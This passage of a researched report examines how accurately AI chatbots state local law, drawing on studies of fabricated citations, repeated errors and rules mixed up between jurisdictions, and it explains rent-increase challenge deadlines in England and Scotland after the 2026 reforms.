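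*Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could cite Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation. Without any documents, the model cited no provision correctly, and 81% of its citations were to provisions that did not exist. With retrieval, it scored up to 0.44 out of 1, with half marks given for the right section without the right subsection. The researchers call the results preliminary because the test had only 27 questions and people had yet to verify the answers. The results are also weak evidence about the far larger models behind popular chatbots.

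Recent evidence on consumer law is more limited. In 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions to each of six AI tools, scoring ChatGPT 64 out of 100 and Meta AI 55. But the questions also covered health, travel and personal finance, and the scores combined accuracy with qualities such as clarity, so they don't show how often the tools got consumer law wrong.

### When the same answer comes back

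A user who can't find an error rate for their own city might ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Curran and colleagues found some support for this method. They counted how many of a model's ten replies matched the most common one word for word, and compared that count with the error rate. The correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the error rate always fell as the number of matching replies rose.

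These correlations appear to compare ten groups of answers, from those that came up once to those that came up all ten times. The groups fell in nearly the expected order, but the correlations don't measure how likely a particular repeated answer is to be right. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, than for the other two models. The researchers set the models to vary their wording as little as possible, which users of ordinary chatbots usually can't do.

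Newer models can repeat the same mistake very consistently. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about three income limits for Medicaid and related health insurance for people on low incomes. The limits vary by state, so Feng asked about each one for all 50 American states and the District of Columbia, and asked each of the 153 questions twice.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same figure both times for 93% of the questions, but its share of correct answers ranged from 28% to 68%, depending on the limit. Feng found that 62 of the 142 figures it repeated were wrong, not counting those that only followed a different reporting convention. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its figure for 77% of the questions, and 51 of those 118 figures were wrong.

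Feng's test used only two attempts, and a model can repeat a single number more easily than a paragraph. But a tenant who asks for a deadline also wants a single number, so the comparison is fair. The tenant has good reason to doubt a number that changes between attempts, and still needs to check one that stays the same.

Asking several different models has a similar weakness. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one.

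### Why accuracy might differ between places

Curran and colleagues argue that models do better on widely discussed laws. They note that California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so California's laws probably feature in more articles, law firm guides and forum posts. They also point out that, within Australia, 39% of answers citing the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, contained errors, while every answer citing New South Wales's Residential Tenancies Act contained an error.

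The researchers' own results show that population is at best a rough guide to accuracy. The models made more errors about London than about Los Angeles, even though England has more people than California. On employment, they did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles, despite Australia's smaller population. The amount written about a law could still explain both results, but the researchers did not measure it.

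A comparison of two data protection laws gives the explanation stronger support. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three freely available models on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which websites around the world discuss, and on Saudi Arabia's newer Personal Data Protection Law. The models were asked to name the article that governed a given matter, such as transferring data abroad, and could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

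On these questions, the models named the correct article of the GDPR 94% to 100% of the time. For the Saudi law, GPT-OSS-120B was correct 7% of the time, Nemotron-3-Super-120B 13% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40%. Where the Saudi law contained an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, which suggests that the models had learned something about the law but not its exact numbering.

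Alrajeh asked every question in both Arabic and English to see whether language was the cause. Two models did slightly better in English and the third did better in Arabic, so language made no consistent difference. Wang and Suresh found that the language of a prompt affects which country's law a model assumes. The two findings are compatible because Alrajeh's questions named the law, so the models did not have to infer the country. Someone in Riyadh who switches from Arabic to English may therefore change which law a chatbot assumes without making it more accurate about Saudi law.

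The models' confidence ratings also did little to reveal the gap. Alrajeh asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 1, and they gave 91% of the fabricated citations at least 0.8.

The comparison does not rule out other explanations. The Saudi law is newer than the GDPR and has since changed, so some of the training text may describe an earlier version. The Saudi law also leaves many deadlines to separate regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the law set such a deadline, the correct answer was that none did, but the models named an article in six of nine cases. Usage limits reduced the test from 720 planned answers to 372, though these were spread evenly across the two laws and languages. Alrajeh, like Curran and colleagues, had no measure of how much text about each law the models' training data contained.

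Older evidence on American court decisions shows a broadly similar pattern. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked four models about randomly chosen federal cases and found that the models hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time. They were most accurate on the Supreme Court and least accurate on the district courts, where most cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, they did better on those that other decisions cite most.

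Among the federal appeals courts, the models did particularly well on those covering California and New York. They did worst on the court for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's importance doesn't guarantee that models will be accurate about it. This doesn't disprove the explanation based on the amount of text online, because an influential court may not have the most text online.

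Accuracy also varies with the age of the law. Dahl and colleagues found that the models did worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases. In Colombia, four of the ten hardest written questions asked for the exact article of a single statute passed in 2022. Answers about a place that has recently reformed its tenancy law could therefore contain more errors than the place's size would suggest, until the training data includes enough text about the new rules.

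The way a place organises its laws may also affect accuracy. A model has fewer chances to pick the wrong statute when there are fewer to choose from, regardless of how much text there is about them. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. For example, California puts most of its family law in one code, while the London answers drew on several acts.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count how often each place's law appears in a model's training text and compare the counts with the model's accuracy for each place. Neither Curran and colleagues nor Alrajeh could do this, but some developers publish their models' training text, which would make the count possible. The comparison would also need to account for how recently each law had changed and how many statutes it was spread across.

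Existing tests also cover a narrow range of places. Manrique and colleagues cite a review of 41 legal tests, of which only six covered Latin America, all of them Brazilian. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes a similar shortage of large tests for places such as Taiwan, whose law follows the civil-law tradition of continental Europe. *CrossLex* (2026) applies Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts, but three legal systems are too few to show whether accuracy rises with the amount of text available on each one.

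The United States would suit a larger test because its states have different rules but share a language and much of their legal vocabulary. Housing Statute QA, a set of yes-or-no questions on landlord and tenant law, already provides some of the material. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), the answers to 183 of 226 groups of its questions vary by jurisdiction. The answers reflect the law at the start of 2021, so researchers would have to update them before testing current models. They would also need to grade the deadline and remedy a chatbot gives, as well as its citation, and to test each model with and without search, since a chatbot that can find a state's statute may depend much less on how often that statute appeared in its training text.

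## Telling another place's rule from an outdated or invented one

An error rate shows how often a chatbot is wrong, but not where its wrong figures come from. Suppose a tenant in Connecticut asks how long the landlord has to return a deposit, and the chatbot replies "30 days". The correct limit is 21 days, according to the State of Connecticut's *Rental Security Deposits*, unless the tenant has not given the landlord a forwarding address in writing. The 30 days could be Washington State's limit, set by its legislature in *RCW 59.18.280*. It could also be Connecticut's earlier limit, or a plausible number the model produced without drawing on either rule.

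A wrong answer may give another jurisdiction's rule, an outdated rule, or an invented figure. Most tests, including the three-city comparison by Curran and colleagues, don't distinguish between these errors.

### Why the cause matters

The tenant only needs the right number, but whoever maintains the chatbot also needs to know why it got the number wrong, because a fix for one cause may do nothing for another.

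Giving the model up-to-date law can correct an answer based on an outdated rule. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German provisions that changed after two older models had finished training. In one, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's termination notice in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be a signed letter, but since then an email has been enough.

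Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. When the researchers supplied provisions in force on the date of the dispute, both models were correct on 83% to 87%. Ordinary web search helped less, raising ChatGPT-5.1 to 47% and Claude to 63%.

Replacing an outdated rule with the current one doesn't correct an answer if the earlier version governs the dispute. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked eleven models about French tax law as it stood on past dates. The models averaged 2.7% correct when they could search only the current texts, and 98.3% when they could search every version of each provision, labelled with its dates.

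The low score was largely guaranteed because the researchers kept only questions that no model could answer from memory, and the current text lacked the right figure for 208 of those 209 questions. The high score is more informative because it shows that the models could use the right version once the search found it.

If a model confuses Connecticut's law with Washington's, its documents need to be labeled by place, and its search has to exclude other places' laws. Adding dates to the documents won't fix this error. To prevent invented figures, the chatbot could be limited to deadlines it can support with a passage, and otherwise say that it found none.

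The error may also come from a document the chatbot found. A page on the legal information site FlowLawyers, marked "last verified" in April 2026, still gives Connecticut's old 30-day rule. A chatbot that relied on this page would repeat the outdated rule even after searching, and a newer model might do the same.

### Feng's procedure

Feng designed the Medicaid test to separate these causes. It has six steps:

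1. Fix the wording. Every question had the form "As of July 2025, what is [quantity] in [state]?" The quantity was one of three income limits, for pregnant women, infants or parents, and the question defined it exactly.
2. Vary only the state. This produced the 153 questions.
3. List every value the state has held. Feng took the current limits from an official data book and the earlier ones from its editions back to 2018. The list also included each limit in its other published form, because some tables add an allowance of five percentage points and others leave it out.
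4. Check a wrong answer against the state's own values first. A match with an earlier limit counts as outdated. A match with the other published form counts as a difference in reporting.
5. Check the remaining answers against three standard federal figures, and then against other states' current values. An answer that matches only another state's value is a substitution. An answer that matches nothing is unsupported.
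6. Ask each question twice in separate conversations, and count only answers that repeat.

The order of the checks matters because the same number can appear in several rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so Feng classed the answer as outdated. For Indiana, Claude gave 218%, which matches Kentucky's limit but no Indiana limit since 2018, so Feng classed that answer as a substitution.

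Feng chose the questions, lists and order of checks before collecting the reported answers, and so could not adjust them to make the result more striking.

### What the wrong figures matched

GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly gave another state's current value for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. The table sorts every wrong figure that each model gave twice.

| What the figure matched | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
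|---|---|---|
| An earlier value for the same state | 16 | 22 |
| A standard federal figure | 6 | 8 |
| Another state's current value | 25 | 10 |
| None of these | 15 | 11 |
| Total | 62 | 51 |

The main cause of errors depended on the question as well as the model. Outdated values were the most common error on the limit for parents. Many states set that limit in dollars, so the equivalent percentage changes every year. When GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's limit, the question was usually about pregnant women or infants. For example, it gave New York's 405% as the limit for infants in New Mexico.

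The number of wrong answers attributed to another state's rule depends on which other explanations are ruled out first. If Feng had counted every repeated wrong answer that equalled another state's value, the totals would have been 47 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Claude. Excluding answers that match the other published form or three earlier editions reduces them to 32 and 16, and checking every edition since 2018 gives the 25 and 10. Also excluding answers that match any other number in the state's own entries leaves 15 and 8.

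The difference between the models is less certain than the counts of 25 and 10 suggest. Those counts include only repeated errors, and Claude changed its answer more often, so more of its errors were excluded. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's value in at least one of its two answers on 34 questions, and Claude did so on 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These are Medicaid income limits, not tenancy or consumer rules. Both models answered without looking anything up and at their lowest reasoning settings, so they did little or no working out before replying. The results therefore can't show how often a chatbot that searches the web would give a tenant another state's deposit deadline. The procedure would work for any rule that has a single value in each place.

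### What a match can prove

A match shows that a figure is consistent with a source, but not that the model used that source. Feng (2026) formalizes the problem in *GT-FENG*. Each rule has a value *G(q, j, t, d)*, where *q* is the quantity, *j* the jurisdiction, *t* the time and *d* the definition. For a question about one combination, *(Q, J, T, D)*, an answer *A* is correct if it equals *G(Q, J, T, D)*.

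For a wrong answer, Feng collects every other recorded combination whose value is also *A*. If these differ from the question only in *j*, the answer looks like a substitution. If they differ only in *t*, it looks outdated. If both kinds of match exist, Feng calls the answer ambiguous. This label is more cautious than the one the earlier test gave Oklahoma's 41%.

When two sources contain the same value, it is impossible to determine which one the model used from the question, the answer and the records alone. The evidence would be the same either way, so a method that always names one source must be wrong in one of the two cases.

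Feng tested the labels on answers whose origin was known. A note before each of 38 questions gave the state's own 2018 limit, and most of the seven models' answers repeated it. Feng first compared the answers that repeated it only with other states' current values. Half matched another state's value, although all of them came from the state's own past. When the comparison also included the full history of values, 49% matched only earlier values of the same state, and the rest remained ambiguous.

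The follow-up also repeated the Medicaid test with nine models. At first, 58.6% of their repeated wrong answers could be traced only to other states. That share fell to 33.1% as Feng added more of each state's own records.

Some of this fall was bound to happen, because an answer is more likely to match a number by chance when the list is longer. To measure this effect, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the comparison. The share still fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for the real answers. The 10-point difference suggests that the models had often learned something about the right state, but in an old or different form. Most of that difference came from four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

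Some weaker models gave the same figure for state after state. Gemma 4 31B did this and was right only 3% of the time. A repeated figure will match some state's rule by chance, so a reader who checks one answer at a time can mistake it for a rule taken from that state. Comparing the answers for all the states makes the repetition obvious.

Wrong yes-or-no answers are even harder to trace to a source. When Feng turned the Medicaid questions into yes-or-no questions, each of the 910 repeated wrong answers was consistent with several sources. A wrong "yes" to "Can my landlord charge me for repainting?" would likewise match the law of every state where the answer is yes.

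Whether a figure can be called invented also depends on how complete the records are. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law as it stood on stated dates. The model answered 47% of 880 questions correctly, gave an outdated value for 6.5%, and gave some other wrong answer to 408. Of those 408 answers, 359 matched no recorded version of the rule.

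Invention may therefore be a much larger problem for Norwegian law than for Medicaid, where only about a quarter of the two models' repeated errors matched nothing. But Nicolaysen compared each answer only with the history of the rule in question. Some of the 359 could be real figures from a neighbouring provision, from another country, or from before the records began.

Nicolaysen also found that a guess can be mistaken for an outdated answer when a rule has had many past values, because the guess is more likely to match one of them. In a second run with other models, outdated answers appeared to be 17.8 percentage points more common for rules that had changed after a model's training ended, but those rules also tended to have more past values. When only the most recent different value counted as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points, small enough to be due to chance.

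### An illustration with four invented states

Deposit deadlines are likely to be harder to trace than Medicaid limits, because they tend to be a few familiar numbers, such as 14, 21 or 30 days, while each Medicaid limit takes 30 to 36 different values across the 51 places. The states, rules and answers in this table are invented. A researcher has asked a chatbot twice, "How many days does a landlord in [state] have to return a deposit?"

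| State | Current limit | Earlier limit | Chatbot's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 days | 30 days | 30 and 30 | Outdated rule |
| B | 21 days | None | 45 and 45 | State D's rule |
| C | 30 days | 21 days | 10 and 10 | No match |
| D | 45 days | 60 days | 14 and 21 | Not counted |

In State A, the answer matches both the state's earlier limit and State C's current one. Feng's original procedure checks State A's own history first, so it classifies the answer as outdated, while the later method would classify it as ambiguous. A researcher without a record of the earlier limit would have attributed the answer to State C's limit.

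State B has never had a 45-day limit, so the answer counts as a substitution from State D. That classification could change if the researcher read more of State B's law and found, for example, that landlords also have 45 days to send a final repair bill. The chatbot might then have given the wrong State B deadline, and Feng's strictest check would remove the answer from the count.

The answer for State C matches none of the listed limits, so it may be invented. Both answers for State D are wrong, but the procedure leaves them out because they differ from each other.

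Simple matching would have found two substitutions, in States A and B, but the procedure finds only one. The three answers also need different repairs. State A's needs a check on the date of the chatbot's sources, State B's needs a filter by state, and State C's needs a rule that every deadline must have a source.

If the chatbot had instead answered "30 days" for all four states, the answer would have been correct in State C, but it would have looked like an outdated rule in State A and like State C's rule in States B and D. The simplest explanation would be that the chatbot gives 30 days wherever the tenant lives.

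### The same facts under three legal systems

Feng's test covers single numbers in one country. *CrossLex* tests whether models can distinguish the whole legal conclusions that follow from the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. Its 6,149 questions cover 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law.

In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the 16-year-old may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent, given before or after the purchase.

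The models had three tasks. The first was a multiple-choice question about one named place. In the second, they had to choose the entirely correct option from several combinations of conclusions for all three places. In the third, they had to match each place to a conclusion from a pool.

The researchers also scored the laws each model cited. A score of 100 means the model cited exactly the expected sources. Missing and unnecessary citations both lower the score. The table shows five of the 17 models.

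| Model | One place, correct | Combination, correct | Matching, all correct | One place, citations | Matching, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 60.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 60.0 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1 | 24.4 |

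All five models were almost perfect on the first two tasks but did worse on matching. Their citations were much weaker than their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question about a single place correctly but scored only 46.1 for its sources.

The researchers built a retrieval system that identified the place and then searched its law for relevant texts. This improved the choice of answer in some settings, but brought only a limited gain on a combined score that required both a correct answer and the right sources. The models still had to draw the right conclusion from each text. Training small models on similar questions raised the combined score substantially more.

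### How far to trust the CrossLex scores

The near-perfect scores for single places probably overstate how accurately models answer consumers' real questions, which aren't filtered as the test questions were. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions. This removed many unclear or faulty questions, but it must also have removed valid ones that models find difficult.

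The filter also applied to the matching questions, so some of the low scores are surprising. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are successors to the three models that had agreed on every answer. Yet GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got fewer than half of the matching questions completely right, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 30.4%.

The scores for each place suggest that mistakes about the three places tend to occur together. GPT-5.6 matched the right conclusion to China 47.6% of the time, to California 46.6% and to Germany 50.7%, and it got all three right 43.7% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all three right only about 11% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was similar, scoring 42% to 45% for each place and 40.5% for all three, against an expected 9%.

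The two models therefore usually answered a question correctly for all three places or wrongly for all three. If each score covers the same set of questions, GPT-5.6 was wrong about California, Germany and China on at least 42% of them, and Gemini on at least 48%. A model that only swapped the Californian and German conclusions would still have been right about China.

Whole answers may therefore have failed for a reason unrelated to the law, such as a format that the scoring program could not read. This is an inference from the published scores, but *CrossLex* treats the low results as failures to connect conclusions with places. Unusually difficult questions could also cause several mistakes at once, though that fits poorly with the earlier models' agreement on the answers. Reading the models' raw replies would show which explanation is correct.

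The results for GLM-5.2 look more like real confusion between places. It was right about China 78% of the time, Germany 83% and California 88%, but about all three only 63% of the time, so it often got one place wrong while getting another right. Claude Opus 4.8 made far fewer such mistakes, but it also did worse at matching than on questions about a single place. A shopper who needs only the German rule therefore has reason to ask about Germany alone instead of requesting a comparison.

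## Checking a deadline in a tenancy dispute

A tenant who knows which jurisdiction's law applies still has to use it to work out the date of the deadline. Even if a chatbot gives the right number of days, the tenant may still end up with the wrong date.

### From a rule to a date

Working out a legal deadline takes six steps, and an answer can go wrong at any of them. Most tests grade the answer as a whole, so it isn't known which step causes the most errors.

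1. Find the event that starts the clock. It may be the day the tenant receives a letter, the day the tenancy ends or a date printed in a notice. A reply such as "You have 21 days" leaves it out.
2. Find the length of the period, and whose period it is. Web pages often give the landlord's notice period next to the tenant's time to object, and a chatbot may confuse them.
3. Count the days. Some rules count only working days, some leave out the first day, and some move a last day that falls on a weekend. A chatbot may use a counting method from another place or procedure.
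4. Work out when the notice legally arrived. The law may treat a posted or emailed notice as arriving later than the landlord sent it. A chatbot can only count from the date the user gives, which may be the one at the top of the letter.
5. Establish what the tenant has to do by the last day, and before whom. "Challenge the increase by 30 November" could leave a tenant arguing with the letting agent until it is too late to apply to a tribunal.
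6. Check whether anyone can excuse lateness. A chatbot may say that a tribunal will accept a good reason, which is true in some procedures and false in others.

### A notice received on 7 September 2026: England

Suppose a private tenant receives a rent-increase notice on Monday 7 September 2026 and asks a chatbot how long they have to challenge it.

In England, the landlord must give notice of a rent increase under section 13 of the Housing Act 1988. To challenge the increase, the tenant must apply to the First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber), which decides rent disputes, before the date the new rent is due to start. The deadline is therefore not a fixed number of days after the tenant receives the notice. According to *Rent increases for assured tenants*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, the start date must be at least two months after the landlord serves the notice and fall on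 the first day of a tenancy period.

Two months from 7 September is 7 November. If the tenancy runs from the first of each month, the next period begins on 1 December, so the tenant's last day to apply is Monday 30 November. If the tenancy runs from the 15th, the rent can rise on Sunday 15 November, and the last day is Saturday 14 November. The landlord can also choose a later date, which gives the tenant more time. A chatbot therefore can't calculate the last day without the notice. It can only give the instruction to apply before the start date in the notice, and prompt the tenant for that date.

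A chatbot could easily answer "two months" instead, which is the minimum notice the landlord must give. If the rent rises on 1 December, a tenant who remembers the notice on 10 November might then give up with almost three weeks left.

If the landlord instead gives too little notice, for example with a start date of 1 November, the tenant would be unwise to rely on the two months and wait. The UK government's guidance, *Apply for an open market rent determination*, tells tenants to apply before the start date in the notice and says they can challenge the notice's validity and the rent in the same application.

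### How strict the English limit is

The tribunal must receive the application before the rent is due to rise, according to the government's *Taking part in an application to the residential property tribunal*. An application posted on the last day will arrive too late. Shelter notes that the tribunal cannot extend the deadline.

A Watford tenant's new rent was due to start on 8 April 2025. The First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) (2025) received the tenant's application that day and struck it out because the deadline was 7 April. In February 2025, the tribunal also struck out a Hertfordshire tenant's application that arrived two days after the new rent was due to start. The tenant said they had been waiting for a copy of the tenancy agreement. The government now tells tenants in its guidance to apply in time even if they are still collecting evidence.

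A third tenant, in London, received a covering letter that gave 1 May 2026 as the start date for the new rent, but the landlord's notice itself gave 5 April. The tenant applied on 30 April, and the First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) (2026) ruled in July that it had no power to set the rent. A chatbot given only the covering letter would have calculated the wrong deadline even if its reasoning was correct. All three cases concerned notices given before the law changed in May 2026, but the old law also required tenants to apply before the start date.

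Missing the deadline can cost a tenant money even if the landlord's figure is fair. In *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI*, Loosemore (2026) points out that the tenant keeps paying the old rent while the tribunal decides, which takes more than four months on average. On a typical rent of £1,500 a month, delaying a 4% increase by four months would save £240, compared with an application fee of £47. Loosemore estimates that only about 0.1% of tenants challenge an increase, but he expects AI agents to make applying so easy that the system becomes unsustainable.

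### The same notice in Scotland

In Scotland, a tenant can refer a rent increase to a rent officer, an official who decides what the rent should be. Under the *Private Housing (Tenancies) (Scotland) Act 2016*, the tenant must do so by the end of the 21st day after receiving the notice of the increase. For a notice received on 7 September, the deadline is the end of Monday 28 September.

The landlord must give three months' notice, so the rent cannot rise until 8 December, more than ten weeks after the tenant's deadline. North Lanarkshire Council's *Private residential tenancy* gives the same three-month and 21-day periods and names Rent Service Scotland as the body to contact.

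A tenant may need to work out the date of receipt. MyLawyer's *Rent reviews (Scotland)*, a guide from a commercial legal site, tells landlords to allow 48 hours for a notice sent by post or email. A notice emailed on Saturday 5 September would then count as arriving on Monday 7 September. A tenant who is unsure can count from the day the landlord sent it, which gives a deadline of 26 September, only two days earlier than counting from Monday.

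Two more deadlines follow. The rent officer first issues a provisional order, and the tenant has 14 days to ask for another look at the figures. After the final order, the tenant has 14 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland. An answer that gives only 28 September is correct but leaves out these later deadlines.

A chatbot that searches the Act might also find the wrong Scottish rule. *Private Housing (Tenancies) (Scotland) Act 2016, Section 43N* gives tenants 30 days to tell the landlord that an increase exceeds a permitted rate. If they don't settle the matter, the tenant can go to a rent officer up to 42 days after the landlord receives that message. The section is part of a new scheme for rent control areas, and in February 2026 the provision that separates tenancies in those areas from the others was not yet in force. A tenant under the ordinary rule who relied on the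 30 days and waited until 7 October would miss the deadline by nine days.

The table compares the two countries for a notice received on 7 September, assuming that the English tenancy runs from the first of each month and the Scottish home is outside any special rent zone.

| Step | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the deadline | The start date in the notice | The day the tenant receives the notice |
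| Earliest date for the new rent | 1 December | 8 December |
| Last day to challenge | 30 November, if the rent rises on 1 December | 28 September |
| Where to apply | First-tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) | Rent officer |
| If the decision comes after the proposed start date | The tenant owes no extra rent for the wait | The tenant owes any increase from the proposed date |

### Following the wrong place's rule

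A tenant in Glasgow who follows the English rule might plan to apply in late November, two months after the Scottish deadline. The landlord's full increase would then take effect, even if the new rent was far above the market rent.

A tenant in London who follows the Scottish rule and applies early still meets the deadline, but may send the application to the wrong body. It is worse if the tenant first asks in October, hears that the 21 days are over, and gives up with weeks left to apply.

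The difference in the last row of the table can also change how much a tenant owes. Suppose a Scottish tenant pays £1,000 a month and the landlord proposes £1,100 from 8 December. The rent officer sets the rent at £1,080 from 8 March. The tenant then owes the landlord £80 for each of the three months in between, or £240. An English tenant would owe nothing for those months if a tribunal made the same decision. A chatbot that gave the Scottish tenant the English rule could leave them with a debt they hadn't saved for.

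American counting rules, such as the federal appeal rule that moves a weekend deadline to the next working day, could mislead an English tenant too. A tenant whose last day to apply was Saturday 14 November might therefore wait until Monday 16 November. By then the new rent would have started, and the tribunal would probably have to reject the application.

A chatbot could make a less obvious mistake about Wales. Landlords there must also give at least two months' notice, but they use Form RHW12, according to *How much can a landlord increase rent in 2026?*, a guide from the NRLA, a landlords' association. A chatbot that gave a Cardiff tenant the English rule would get the form wrong but the notice period right, which could make the rest of the answer seem reliable.

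### What changed in England in 2026

England's Renters' Rights Act 2025 changed the rules for most private tenancies on 1 May 2026. The table is based on guidance from Shelter and the UK government. The notice period is for a monthly tenancy.

| Question | Old rule | Rule from 1 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the landlord evict without giving a reason? | Yes, with a section 21 notice | No, the landlord needs a legal ground |
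| Can a clause in the tenancy agreement raise the rent? | Yes | No |
| How much notice must the landlord give of an increase? | One month | Two months |
| Which form must the landlord use for a section 13 notice? | Form 4 | Form 4A |
| When must the tenant apply to the tribunal? | Before the new rent starts | Before the new rent starts |
| Can the tribunal set a higher rent than the landlord asked for? | Yes | No |
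| Can the tribunal backdate the increase? | Yes | No |
| What does it cost to apply? | Nothing | £47 |

A model trained before the reform could get the tenant's deadline right, because that rule stayed the same, but it would probably get the risks wrong. It might warn that the tribunal could set an even higher rent and backdate it, which used to be a good reason for caution. Today that warning could discourage a tenant with a strong case. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) reports one strong case, in which a Londoner's AI-assisted challenge won a rent reduction.

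The same model would give the outdated answer that a landlord can end a tenancy without giving a reason. Section 21 notices allowed this "no-fault" eviction, but landlords can't serve them since 1 May. The landlord now needs a ground, such as wanting to sell the home or live in it, according to the government's *Assured periodic tenancies*. A tenant who receives a new section 21 notice in September 2026 and asks an outdated model about it might prepare to move out, or drop a rent challenge for fear of eviction.

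A newer model's training data may cover the reform, but the model may still get the date wrong. Parliament passed the Act in 2025, and many articles therefore described the new rules as still to come. If a model was trained on those articles, a tenant who asks it in September 2026 might read that no-fault eviction will end "soon".

### Which version of the law applies

An answer based only on the new rules can also be wrong, because the old rules still govern some notices. For rent increases, the date the landlord served the notice usually determines which rules apply.

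Suppose two neighbours apply to the tribunal in May 2026 after receiving notices of a higher rent, one on 20 April for an increase from 1 June and the other on 4 May for an increase from 1 August. The first tenant pays no fee, but the tribunal can set a rent above the landlord's figure and backdate it to 1 June. The second tenant pays £47 and faces neither risk. A chatbot that asked only for today's date would give both tenants the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.

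A rent increase under a clause in the tenancy agreement doesn't apply if the landlord and tenant agreed it before 1 May but it was due to take effect afterwards, according to the government's *Assured periodic tenancies*.

If the landlord had served a valid section 21 eviction notice before 1 May, the old rent rules continued until that notice expired or until 31 July 2026, whichever came first. Shelter explains that the landlord could still use a rent clause during that time. The law firm Reed Smith's *Renters' Rights Act 2025 now in force* gives 31 July as the last day for landlords to start court proceedings based on an old section 21 notice. A tenant who asks about such a notice in September therefore needs to find out whether the landlord went to court by that date.

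The form also depends on the type of landlord. Most private tenants now apply on Form MR1 or online. The government's Form 6 is for tenants of social housing, where the old rules still apply, and for a few private tenants who received an eviction notice before 1 May. A good answer to the September question therefore includes questions about who the landlord is, when the landlord served the notice, what start date it gives and whether the tenant has had an eviction notice.

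The government's legislation website prints the old and new wording of *Housing Act 1988, Section 14* together, because the change applies only to some tenancies. Subsection (7), which lets the tribunal backdate an increase, still appears in full. Parliament removed it for specified purposes from 1 May 2026, but this is stated only in a note below the section. A chatbot that retrieved the subsection without the note could quote the statute accurately and still give a private tenant the old rule.

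### Wrong answers that a search can find

As with FlowLawyers' page on Connecticut deposits, a search about the English reform can lead a chatbot to pages that are outdated or wrong.

Some pages are old. *What happens if a Landlord serves a rent increase notice*, by the law firm Anthony Gold, describes one month's notice as the current rule. Feng's method would classify an answer based on it as outdated. Shelter's *Challenging a rent increase*, written before the reform, sets out the "current rules" beside those that would apply from 1 May 2026. The page is accurate for its date, but a chatbot that took "current" literally would give the old rules.

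A page can also be right about the deadline but outdated on another point. BPP University's page correctly describes the tribunal's time limit as strict. It also says the tribunal cannot decide whether a section 13 notice is valid, but the Act has since allowed the tribunal to reject an increase because the notice is invalid. A private tenant with a defective notice who relies on the page might leave out their best argument.

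Other pages misstate the new law itself. A guide for landlords from the insurer AXA (2026), dated 11 August, states that from 1 May 2026 landlords must give at least 28 days' notice of a rent increase. A tenant who believed this might accept an increase in early October, although a notice served on 7 September could not raise the rent before November. Hauzo's *Rent Increases Under the Renters' Rights Act 2025*, a guide on a small website for landlords, states that tenants have 15 days to accept or challenge an increase, but the law contains no such limit. For the September notice, those 15 days would end on 22 September, more than two months before the actual deadline of 30 November.

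Reliable advisers don't always agree on details either. Shelter's *How to challenge a rent increase in the tribunal*, updated in August 2026, and Citizens Advice's *Challenging a rent increase* both tell tenants to use Form Rents 1, while the government's page links to Form MR1. These may be old and new names for the same form. A tenant can avoid the problem by downloading the form from the government's page on the day they apply.

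### Chatbots on the new tenancy rules

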